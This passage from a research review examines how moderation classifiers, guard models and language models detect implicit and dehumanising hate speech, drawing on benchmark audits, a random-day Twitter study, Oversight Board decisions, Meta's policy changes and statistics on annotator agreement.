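and at least one of them has an error rate of *d*/2 or more. If they disagree on 30% of the sentences, one of them is wrong about at least 15%, but the disagreement doesn't identify which. Agreement offers even less reassurance, because two systems that both pass every zoo sentence agree perfectly. The inequality also fails when the systems apply different policies, since both verdicts can then be correct.

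Fasching and Lelkes use the term "implicit hate" for positive sentences containing a slur, such as "All [SLUR] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave sentences with anti-Black slurs average scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint gave them between 0.018 and 0.142. Apparently, the slur determined Claude's scores and the praise influenced the endpoint's. Under the definitions used here, the insult is explicit because the slur states it. The result therefore shows how the systems weigh a slur against friendly words, but not whether they can infer an insult.

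Positive sentences without slurs mostly scored below 0.02. The averages for Mistral's endpoint and Perspective were higher, at around 0.1, partly because of high scores for a few groups. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes discuss Mistral's score as a false positive, but it is arguably the better one, because many policies prohibit praising hate groups and Vidgen and colleagues' dataset has a label for such praise.

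The published results break the scores down only by system and by group, so they do not show whether the seven systems rate explicit dehumanisation, through animal and disease metaphors ("are animals", "are a plague on society"), as more or less hateful than the attribution of negative traits ("don't work hard enough"). Every group appears with every hostile phrase, so average scores for each phrase would allow this comparison.

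The general models' answers varied less with the prompt than those of the small models in the HateCheck experiments with definitions. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, some with a definition of hate speech and some without, and each model gave nearly the same answers to all ten (Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9). A definition makes little difference when the sentences are blunt, though, and the same models might be less consistent on less explicit remarks, such as one about someone's parking.

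### Newer systems

The most recent audit, by Chance and Chang, appeared in November 2026, but it covers slurs, not implicit derogation. They tested OpenAI's omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and four general models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had judged whether each post's use of the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. None of the systems agreed reliably with these judgements, and those built for moderation performed about as well as the general models. All of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

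Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions could affect only systems that take their policy from the prompt, and they changed those systems' explanations more than their decisions. A line about implied insults could well have the same effect. A system might start to mention the comparison with animals in its explanation and still allow the post.

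A written policy can cover dehumanisation without the model detecting it well. Llama Guard 3's hate category includes text that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race, which should cover both the vermin and the zoo sentences. WildGuard's documentation lists hate speech without defining it. The model gives three yes-or-no answers (whether a user's request is harmful, whether a chatbot's response is harmful, and whether that response is a refusal), so its output doesn't show which rule it applied.

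Several guard models are newer than any tested in the four audits of 2025. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, includes three from 2025: Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. It measures general safety, and none of the three has a published miss rate for implicit or dehumanising derogation. Because gpt-oss-safeguard has no policy of its own, *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another guard model, had to supply one to include it in a comparison. Anyone who audits gpt-oss-safeguard for implicit derogation will first have to decide how the policy should describe an implied insult.

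## Evidence from real feeds and platform decisions

The audits used texts that researchers had picked, often in sets where about half were hateful. A real feed is almost entirely harmless, and the little hate in it is whatever people happen to write, so a system can do well on a test set and still be of little use on a website.

### A random day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *HATEDAY* to measure hate-speech detection under ordinary conditions. They started with all the tweets from a 24-hour period beginning on 21 September 2022, about 375 million. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. They didn't search for keywords or topics, so implicit hate should appear in roughly its natural proportion.

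Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral. They worked from detailed written guidelines and had practised until their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, with a range from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

The researchers scored systems by average precision. To calculate it, you rank the posts from highest to lowest hate score and, at each hateful post, work out what share of the posts up to and including that one are hateful. Average precision is the mean of those shares. For example, if the only hateful posts rank first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 75%.

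The systems were Perspective, open classifiers available in August 2024, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. HateCheck has no Indonesian or Turkish version, and Perspective doesn't officially support Turkish.

| Language | Perspective on HateCheck | Perspective on HateDay | Best open classifier on HateDay | Llama 3.1 8B on HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 37.7% | 16.0% | 7.3% |
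| Spanish | 96.0% | 34.1% | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| German | 96.0% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 5.8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 14.5% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | | 11.1% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 10.2% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Turkish | | 6.5% | 1.9% | 2.9% |

Across all systems and samples, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on earlier academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. For the best system in each sample, no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50%.

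Some of that fall would happen even if the systems ranked posts equally well in all three settings. A program that scored posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts, which is 69% in the English HateCheck but only 0.4% in the English tweets. Perspective's 10.1% on the English tweets is about 25 times the random score, but it is still a poor result for a website, which has to work with hate at its real frequency.

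The academic datasets also differ from real feeds in content. In two-thirds of the samples, political hate made up a larger share of HateDay than of academic datasets. Systems did better where the targets researchers had studied matched the targets people attacked (a correlation of 0.76), but the number of labelled examples had no significant relationship with performance. In Nigeria, a classifier built for Nigerian Twitter scored 30.9%, while Perspective scored 8.6%.

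Many false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Others quoted hateful language. In one, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

The low scores for Llama and Aya are weak evidence about language models in general. Both models are small and old by the standards of December 2026, and the researchers tried only one short prompt, which did not define hate speech. They ran it three times per tweet and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. That allows only four possible scores for 20,000 tweets, so many tweets tie and cannot be ranked precisely.

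### What HateDay leaves open about implicit hate

HateDay has no separate label for implicit hate. Its nearest evidence comes from the hateful tweets that the best system in each sample left out of its top-scoring 1%. Annotators had disagreed on a significantly larger share of these missed tweets than of hateful tweets overall. This is consistent with systems tending to miss implicit hate, since implicit posts probably divide annotators more often, but mild open insults can divide them too.

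Political hate is a rival explanation, since it made up a larger share of the misses than of all hate in 10 of the 12 samples. In the German sample, it made up 66% of all hate. One of the paper's examples, translated from German, is "Greens are vermin", an explicit dehumanising metaphor. Neither HateCheck nor Meta treats political allegiance as a protected characteristic, so a system that followed their definitions would correctly pass this tweet, but HateDay would count it as a miss.

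At an average of 0.7%, the whole collection would contain about 1,700 hateful tweets. Sorting them into explicit and implicit would take little work and would give a recall figure for each type. The estimates for single languages would still be rough, because the English sample contains only about 80 hateful tweets and the Kenyan sample 31.

### What rarity does to precision

Suppose that 1% of posts are hateful and that a system has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 posts it flags 80 of the 100 hateful ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So

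precision = 80 / (80 + 990) ≈ 7.5%

and more than nine in ten flagged posts are harmless. On a test set that was half hateful, the same system would have a precision of 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10), or 89%.

Because hateful posts are rare, lowering the threshold to catch implicit hate also flags many harmless posts. The invented example below has 100 hateful posts, 70 explicit and 30 implicit, and the lower threshold produces the figures just given.

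| | High threshold | Low threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate flagged | 56 | 62 | 6 |
| Implicit hate flagged | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 50 | 990 | 940 |
| Precision | 55% | 7.5% | |

The lower threshold raises recall on implicit hate from 20% to 60%, but the site flags 78 more harmless posts for each extra implicitly hateful post it catches. A system that could distinguish "belong in a zoo" from "work in a zoo" would flag far fewer harmless posts for the same recall.

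Removing every flagged post would take down harmless posts from hundreds of people, while human review would require someone to read them all. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reviewing the top-scoring 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most of their samples. Reviewing 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most samples, but for English that meant 5.1 million tweets in a single day. Platforms may do better because they have private models, users' histories and user reports.

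Meta has chosen to miss more hate speech in order to limit wrongful removals. According to the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta said that its classifiers prioritise removing only explicit violations for this reason. A classifier used this way will leave implicit hate online even if it is fairly good at ranking such posts above harmless ones.

### The rats from Knin

Human review doesn't always solve the problem. The Oversight Board's 2022 *Knin cartoon* decision concerned a video that a Croatian Facebook page with over 50,000 followers had posted in December 2021. The video was an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* that relabelled the town of Hamelin as Knin, a Croatian city. The narrator says the rats wanted a "pure rat country" and persecuted the city's people. A piper from the village of Čavoglave then leads the rats into a tractor, and they disappear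 forever.

The video contains no slur and never mentions Serbs. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the 1990s, until Croatian forces retook it in Operation Storm in 1995 and some Serbs fled on tractors. Čavoglave is the home village of a singer whose band is known for an anti-Serb song from the war. Viewers who knew this could tell that the rats represented Serbs, and some objected in the comments.

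The video had more than 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times. In about 40 decisions, Croatian-speaking reviewers wrongly found that it broke no rule, and none of them passed it on to Meta's specialists. After a certain number of such decisions, an automated system began rejecting new reports without another review.

Meta changed its mind only after the Board took up the case. It first concluded that the video broke the spirit of its hate speech policy but not the letter, because it had assumed the policy didn't cover attacks on a group identified only by implication. It later decided that the video broke the letter too.

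The Board agreed with this last view and overruled the original decision to leave the video up. The policy banned comparisons with inferior animals "in written or visual form" and did not require the post to name the group. The Board also found that the video supported expelling Serbs and, by celebrating Operation Storm, contained a veiled threat. It recommended that Meta state clearly that the policy covers implicit references when people would reasonably understand them.

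Like the images in *AnimalFarm*, the video shows the animal, and the viewer has to infer which group is meant. A policy that covers implied targets could still be unclear about implied comparisons, such as the one in the zoo sentence.

I doubt that 40 reviews by Croatian speakers all missed the reference to Operation Storm. Meta told its reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to judge intent, and the Board concluded that the reviewers had been looking for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. An LLM moderator with the same instructions could fail the same way, however well it understood the history.

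### Later misses and a false alarm

The Board's emoji decision, published in February 2026, covers two posts from May 2025. In Brazil, a user posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user relabelled the men as Real Madrid and Barcelona, added text about boys rising in Brazilian football, and used a monkey emoji as the caption. In Ireland, a commenter replied to a video condemning racist abuse, saying they looked forward to "glorious fun with all the" monkeys (written as emojis) out in the street.

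Meta's system classified the Brazilian post as harmless. It took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't identify the language as English with confidence. Twelve people reported the post and 62 reported the comment, but no human reviewed either until users appealed, and the reviewers then left both up. The Board ruled that both compared Black people to monkeys.

These posts are harder to detect than HateCheck's emoji sentences, nearly all of which gpt-3.5-turbo flagged in 2023. Those sentences name the group and use the emoji only for the insult, whereas in the Irish comment the emoji stands for both the group and the insult. The Board also looked at the 150 most popular public posts with the monkey emoji on each of Facebook and Instagram, and found that it mostly accompanied videos of monkeys, memes and pranks. Flagging every post with the emoji would therefore catch many harmless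 posts, as flagging every post with the word "zoo" would.

LLMs played no part in either case. Meta told the Oversight Board that it now uses them as a second opinion, mainly on posts already flagged for removal. In that role, an LLM can prevent wrongful removals but can't find hate that the classifier missed. Meta expects the more advanced AI it is introducing to handle code words and emoji meanings better, according to an April 2026 update to Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025).

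The opposite error appears in the Oversight Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026). In April 2026, a Facebook user wrote in Russian about public anger in Ukraine at the idea of recruiting African workers. The post ridiculed the anger and blamed bad government for Ukrainians "scattering all over the world like cockroaches". Meta's automated systems removed it as dehumanising speech, penalised the account and rejected the appeal, all without human review. The policy lists cockroaches as an example, so a system that relied on the word would make this mistake.

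When the Board asked about the case, Meta's specialists said the removal was an error because the sentence described what some Ukrainians were doing (emigrating) and didn't generalise about their inherent qualities.

Even with time and context, experts can disagree about what a post implies. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, from September 2026, concerns a fabricated video in which a Scottish councillor appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". Most of the Board took this as an accusation against refugees as a whole. A minority thought it attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, and Meta had argued it concerned only some refugees. The Board had split similarly in April 2025 over whether a German post implied that all or most immigrants are gang rapists.

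### How Meta's rule changed

Meta currently bans "comparisons to or generalizations about animals, pathogens, or other sub-human life forms" when they target people for a protected characteristic or their immigration status. The ban covers comparisons to insects, animals in general or those a culture regards as inferior, microbes, and "subhumanity", such as savages and monsters. It doesn't apply to attacks on less than half of a group, so it mattered whether the councillor's "they" meant all refugees.

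Meta rewrote the policy on 7 January 2025 and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". The next table compares the February 2024 version with the current one. The sentences in the table are illustrations, and Meta's internal guidance could treat some of them differently. Tier 1 is the more severe tier and the only one that protects immigrants as such.

| Sentence | February 2024 | Current policy |
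|---|---|---|
| "[GROUP] are cockroaches" | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| "[GROUP] are a cancer" | Tier 1, as disease | Not listed |
| "Women are household objects" | Tier 1 | Not listed |
| "[GROUP] are filthy" | Tier 1 | Tier 2, as an insult |
| "[GROUP] are thieves" | Tier 1 | Tier 2, as an insult |
| "I hate [GROUP]" | Tier 2 | Not listed |
| "[GROUP] belong in a zoo" | Only as an implied comparison | Only as an implied comparison |

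The policy still bans comparisons with animals but no longer bans most comparisons with objects and disease. One exception is comparing Black people to farm equipment, which is still on the Tier 1 list as a harmful stereotype. Because "filthy" moved to Tier 2, calling immigrants filthy no longer breaks the rule. Consistent with this, training material that The Intercept (2025) obtained lists a sentence of this kind about immigrants as an example of permitted speech.

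The same material allows "ALL behavioral statements", a change that could affect implicit derogation more than any other. People often express negative traits as habits, as in "[GROUP] steal everything" or "[GROUP] don't raise their children". Under the guidance as The Intercept describes it, reviewers would treat "[GROUP] are thieves" as an insult but permit "[GROUP] steal everything", although the two statements mean much the same. Meta's explanation of the cockroach error relies on a similar distinction between behaviour and inherent qualities. At the time of the Knin video, the rule on animals also covered "unqualified behavioral statements", but Meta had removed those words by February 2024.

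A rule change can alter a system's recall even when the system stays the same. For example, a test set might contain 100 posts that broke the 2024 rules: 40 compare a group to vermin, 30 compare one to cancer, and 30 say "I hate [GROUP]". A system that flags all 40 vermin posts and 10 of the others has a recall of 50%. Under the current rules, only the vermin posts are clearly still violations. If only those are counted, the system's recall rises to 100%, and the 10 other posts it flagged become false positives.

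HateCheck's gold labels are fixed, so a moderator that applied Meta's current policy exactly would fail the test containing "I hate [GROUP]". The same problem arose when the prompt used narrow legal definitions.

According to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, Meta's policy changes didn't affect the outcomes of the cases published with that statement in April 2025, though the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily.

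### Selected cases and company figures

The Oversight Board can't hear every appeal, so it gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. Its decisions are good evidence of how a particular error happened, because the Board can ask Meta what the classifier did and what instructions the reviewers had. They can't show how often such errors occur, or that implicit posts are moderated less accurately than explicit ones. The cases from April 2025 include what the Board called a "blatant" example of dehumanising speech about disabled people, which had also raised concerns about detection.

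Company figures cover far more posts but depend on the company's own judgements. Meta publishes a "proactive rate", the percentage of violating content it found before anyone reported it. Suppose people publish 100 hateful posts. Meta's systems find 10, a user reports one more, and Meta never identifies the other 89. The proactive rate is 10 out of 11, or 91%, while recall, the share of all hateful posts identified, is 11%. The Knin video would have been among the 89 unidentified posts for nearly two months.

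The figure can also change for reasons unrelated to detection. Since January 2025, Meta has generally removed hateful conduct only after a report from users or trusted partners, except in places such as countries in crisis. That could lower the proactive rate even if the classifiers were as accurate as before. Narrower rules could also reduce the published share of views that go to violating content, even if the number of hostile posts didn't fall.

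Meta states in its April 2026 update that it continuously monitors the precision of its hateful conduct classifiers. It gives no figure for recall, which would show how much implicit hate the classifiers miss.

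## How far people agree on these cases

A model can score low on implicit hate because it is weak or because the gold labels are doubtful. To judge how much of the difficulty comes from the labels, you have to know how far people agree, and the percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of that.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts and each calls ten hateful, but they have only five of those posts in common. They agree on 90% of all the posts, but would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is about 0.44.

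| | Second annotator: hateful | Second annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: hateful | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: harmless | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 posts out of 100. By chance, both would say "hateful" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and "harmless" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the expected agreement is 82% and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If the two annotators had each called half of the 100 posts hateful and had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from datasets with very different shares of hate are therefore only roughly comparable.

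Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several annotators by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. When four of five annotators call a sentence hateful, six of the ten pairs agree. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also works with missing answers and ordered scales. All three equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

### Agreement figures for implicit hate

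For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. A likely reason for such high agreement is that they had already left out humour and other contested content. They also dropped 22 sentences with weak agreement and 151 others with them, but this can't explain the figure, because the kappa seems to cover all 3,901 original sentences.

The agreement score of 0.93 is therefore a poor guide to agreement on implicit hate in general, but it makes HateCheck useful for telling whether errors come from a weak model or from doubtful labels. Mistral 7B missed 42.5% of HateCheck's implicit derogation, and disagreement among annotators can explain very little of that.

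Agreement is usually lower on real posts. Three further papers give figures: *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* (2017); *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), on posts that combine text and images; and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), on tweets from several languages and countries. The table also includes two figures for dehumanisation from studies discussed earlier.

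| Source | What the annotators decided | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Hateful or not | Five per sentence, trained | Fleiss' kappa 0.93 |
| *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* | Hateful or not | Two, after several rounds of discussion | Cohen's kappa 0.86 |
| Gerard and colleagues | Dehumanising or not | Two, trained | Cohen's kappa 0.82 |
| Latent Hatred | Type of implicit hate | Three, trained | Fleiss' kappa 0.61, later 0.55 |
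| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Hateful, offensive or neutral | Three per tweet | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| Engelmann and colleagues | Dehumanising or not | Two | Krippendorff's alpha 0.49 |
| *Deciphering Implicit Hate* | Explicit and implicit hate | Experienced, with at least four weeks' training | Kappa 0.40 |

Only one of the papers, *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, directly compares agreement on implicit and explicit hate. Its annotators agreed more often on whether a post contained implicit hate than on whether it contained explicit hate, so these figures don't show that people agree least about implicit hate. One possible reason is that the instructions explained implicit hate at greater length because the researchers had expected trouble with it. Another is that annotators often couldn't tell whether a slur was hostile or reclaimed without knowing who had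 written it.

The two annotators behind the high 2017 figure used an unusual definition. They counted a tweet as hateful if it spread a stereotype, even if it only repeated the stereotype to discuss it. Many policies would treat some of those tweets as counter-speech. The annotators agreed because they applied the same rule, and kappa doesn't measure whether that rule was a good one.

Latent Hatred bears most directly on published model scores. ElSherief and colleagues decided that its classes were too subtle for crowd workers and trained three research assistants on seven small batches of tweets. The assistants reached a kappa of 0.61 on 150 tweets, and 0.55 on another 150 halfway through the work. Each assistant labelled a separate share of the remaining tweets, so most of these gold labels are one person's judgement.

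The class sizes suggest that chance agreement was about 20%. If so, a kappa of 0.55 means that two assistants chose the same class for roughly 64% of the tweets (0.55 × 0.80 + 0.20). Compared with that figure, GPT-5-chat's macro F1 of 0.58 on the six classes looks much less like a failure. The comparison is loose, because macro F1 isn't a percentage of matching answers and the assistants could also choose "not hate". Still, a model is unlikely to match one assistant's labels much more often than another trained assistant did, unless it has learned the first assistant's habits.

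### How a split opinion becomes a miss

Many datasets take the majority vote of three annotators as the gold label. Suppose that 40% of people would call a certain post hateful. If the three annotators are a random draw, the chance that at least two of them call it hateful is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

About a third of such posts would get the gold label "hateful", and a model that gave most people's answer would be marked as missing all of them. If only 5% of people would call a post hateful, the chance of that label is below 1%. So a dataset with many disputed posts produces more apparent misses than one with clear posts, even for a model that judges both equally well. If implicit posts are more often disputed, this explains part of the lower recall on them.

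### Ten questions for each comment

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, had crowd workers answer ten questions about each comment, because a single label of "hateful" doesn't show what annotators disagreed about. Nine questions covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment attacked or defended a group. The tenth was whether the comment was hate speech.

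The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 workers in the United States. Each worker rated 26 comments, six of which came from a small reference set. Because workers rated some of the same comments, the researchers could distinguish a worker who rarely found anything hateful from one who happened to receive mild comments.

They did so with the kind of Rasch model that Sachdeva and Boudol later applied to LLMs. For a yes-or-no question, it has this simple form:

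log(probability of "yes" / probability of "no") = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − strictness of the annotator

"Strictness" here means requiring a lot before saying yes, so a strict annotator finds less hate.

One reference comment, apparently the abuse of an immigrant described earlier, has a hatefulness score of 1.18, and the dehumanisation question has a difficulty of 0.61. For an annotator with a strictness of 0, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.57, which gives a 64% chance of "yes". The chance falls to 39% for an annotator one unit stricter and rises to 83% for one a unit more lenient. In the model, careful annotators can therefore give opposite answers because they differ in strictness. The 64% is close to the observed figure, as 65.2% of people called the comment dehumanising.

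The next table shows where each question falls on the scale. Its last three columns come from Sachdeva and Boudol's tests on the 70 reference comments. The first two give Krippendorff's alpha among people and among nine LLMs. The third gives the average weighted kappa between each LLM and the median human answer, with close answers counted as partial agreement.

| Question | Difficulty | Agreement among people | Agreement among LLMs | LLMs' match with people |
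|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Respect | −2.26 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Attack or defence | −1.10 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferior status | −0.51 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Violence | 2.22 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
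| Genocide | 3.11 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Dehumanisation is the sixth of the ten questions. People said yes to it less readily than to the question about insult, but much more readily than to the one about violence. They were also a little readier to call a comment dehumanising than to call it hate speech.

Kennedy and colleagues had expected dehumanising comments to rank clearly above merely hostile ones, but the average scores of the two kinds in the reference set were so close that the researchers considered merging them. A comment calling people "human cockroaches" scored 1.51, not far above the 1.18 for the abuse of the immigrant. An implicit comment, which gave the fact that some people were [GROUP] as a sufficient explanation, scored 0.90. These single examples are only illustrations, but the workers evidently didn't treat an implied insult as harmless.

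In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found alphas below 0.5 for all ten questions across the corpus. People agreed less about dehumanisation than about any other question except inferior status. Some of that disagreement was only about degree, since someone who chose "agree" and someone who chose "strongly agree" counted as disagreeing, though both thought the comment dehumanising. Agreement on dehumanisation rose sharply when the researchers reduced its five possible answers to two.

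### Agreement among language models

The nine LLMs agreed with one another more than people did on every question except genocide, but this agreement is a poor sign of accuracy here. On the hate speech question, their agreement with one another was among the highest in the table, yet they matched people's answers least. A panel of LLMs could therefore produce nearly unanimous gold labels that many people would reject.

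The LLMs also used the five answers to the dehumanisation question irregularly, because moving from one answer to the next didn't consistently require a more hateful comment. The alpha of 0.72 had not revealed this problem.

In a wider test of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be stricter in the Rasch sense (a correlation of 0.52), which brought them closer to the median person. Question order mattered mainly for weaker models. When Sachdeva and Boudol put genocide first and sentiment last, GPT-OSS 120B was about half as likely to move up to a more hateful answer. The four models whose answers changed significantly were the least capable of the nine.

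The corpus has no label for implicit hate, so these results don't show whether people and LLMs differ more on implied insults than on explicit ones.

### Beliefs of the annotators

If annotators disagreed only through carelessness, their disagreements would have little to do with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this by having 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swear words. One writer called their dislike of Black doctors "just my preference", and another asked why there was no white history month. These posts are close to the implicit derogation that detectors are said to miss.

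Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so differences in these beliefs account statistically for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Ratings of racism also correlated with believing that hate speech does harm (0.53) and with conservative politics (−0.44).

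The annotators' race made less difference. Black participants gave the posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59, and the two groups' racism ratings didn't differ significantly. Researchers could therefore recruit a racially mixed group of annotators and still get labels that depend heavily on who took part. The averages also show that most people found the posts fairly offensive, so they often disagreed about how offensive the posts were.

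In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post. The links between raters' beliefs and their ratings were in the same direction as in the first study but weaker. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs more closely than the ratings of other people. A system that appears to miss implicit racism may partly be reproducing its annotators' views.

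The study also shows a limitation of the simple Rasch model, which gives each person a single strictness score. People with high racist-belief scores were less likely to find anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to find posts in African American English toxic, and one score can't represent both tendencies. Researchers can add a term for the target group to the model. Sachdeva and colleagues report that an analysis of this kind found annotators were more likely to see hate in comments about groups they belonged to.

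### Personal opinion and detailed instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how much people still disagree when they share a rule. They randomly divided 60 British crowd workers into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. The first group gave personal opinions, the second applied a short definition of hate speech, and the third received detailed guidelines with the same criteria as the definition.

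| Instructions | Average agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

With detailed guidelines, the share of pairs that disagreed fell from 26% to 6%. The short definition had no such effect. Workers who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as workers who gave their opinions, probably because they relied on their own views where the definition was open to interpretation.

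The kappa of 0.20 exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary posts, because the researchers chose only tweets on which the three original annotators had split two to one. The tweets came from a collection that other researchers had built by searching for hate terms, so many of the disputes were probably about slurs and rude words. Guidelines might do less to settle disputes about implied insults.

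The published figures also imply that one of the two labels made up only about 17% of the answers under the detailed guidelines. The original majority votes had labelled half of the tweets hateful. Whichever label was rarer, at least a third of the answers must therefore have contradicted the original labels. The same model output could score very differently against the old and new labels.

### Adding "offensive" as a third answer

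How people label a sentence also depends on which labels they can choose from. Under HateCheck's two labels, "You make me sick" counts as harmless because it doesn't attack a protected group. In a master's thesis at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, Kim (2025) relabelled the sentences in HateCheck and a later extension as hateful, offensive or clean. A sentence is hateful if it attacks a protected characteristic, offensive if it contains other insults or any profanity (even friendly swearing), and clean otherwise.

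Kim then trained a small classifier, RoBERTa, on about 25,000 tweets already labelled with these three categories. On other tweets from the same collection, it had most trouble separating hateful tweets from offensive ones. On the relabelled HateCheck, its main problem was that it often labelled hateful sentences as clean. Kim attributes this partly to the classifier's reliance on openly offensive words.

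Disputes about where "offensive" ends and "hateful" begins can't explain those errors, since the classifier didn't label the sentences as offensive either. The third label thus separates two kinds of miss that a plain "not hateful" label would have combined. Kim also trained a version without offensive tweets. It separated hateful from clean text very well, but its performance collapsed when offensive posts were added to the test.

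### Error to remove or information to keep

Röttger and colleagues describe two ways to treat disagreement. If annotators are supposed to apply one policy, disagreement is a fault caused by misapplied or unclear guidelines. If the dataset is supposed to record what people think, disagreement is part of the result, and a majority vote discards it. They argue that either aim is legitimate but that many dataset creators pursue neither consistently. Annotators get a few rules and fill the gaps with their own opinions, so it is unclear exactly what the resulting labels mean.

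Treating disagreement as error makes more sense when testing a moderator that has to enforce a written policy. The policy is supposed to determine the answer, and detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement in the experiment. Some annotators also do poor work. Sachdeva and colleagues kept only 8,472 of their 11,143 annotators after checking for erratic answers, excessive speed and other problems.

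Making agreement the goal is dangerous because, as Kennedy and colleagues point out, annotators can agree on a biased judgement. If all the annotators had high racist-belief scores, they might largely agree that the remark about Black doctors was acceptable, and a detector that flagged it would then be marked wrong.

Keeping the disagreement avoids this but requires far more annotators per post than most datasets have. With only three annotators, a two-to-one vote could come from a divided public or from one careless worker. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post, which is feasible for 15 posts but hardly for 50,000.

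The two treatments can apply to different sentences in the same dataset. If annotators split over "[GROUP] belong in a zoo" because some thought only open insults counted, a clearer rule should end the dispute. If they split over "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" because some read it as contempt and others as clumsy sympathy, a rule could make them choose the same label, but they would still disagree about what the writer meant.

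## Annotation guidelines for a reliable evaluation

Two annotators may label "[GROUP] belong in a zoo" differently because they disagree about what it means, whether implied insults count, or whether the group is protected. A single label of "hateful" or "harmless" does not show why they disagree. The guideline below replaces that label with seven questions and a fixed rule for combining the answers. Some of it comes from published work, and the rest is inference from the errors that earlier studies found.

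### Start with a definition

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, identify five choices that anyone defining hate speech has to make:

- which groups can be targets
- whether dominant groups count, and if so whether only severe abuse of them does, such as calls for violence
- whether it matters who is speaking, such as a politician or a member of the group
- what has to link the abuse to the group: a stereotype, a slur or a group characteristic, which can simply be the group's name
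- which possible consequences count, from incitement to violence or hatred (standard in most definitions) to discrimination and insult (optional)

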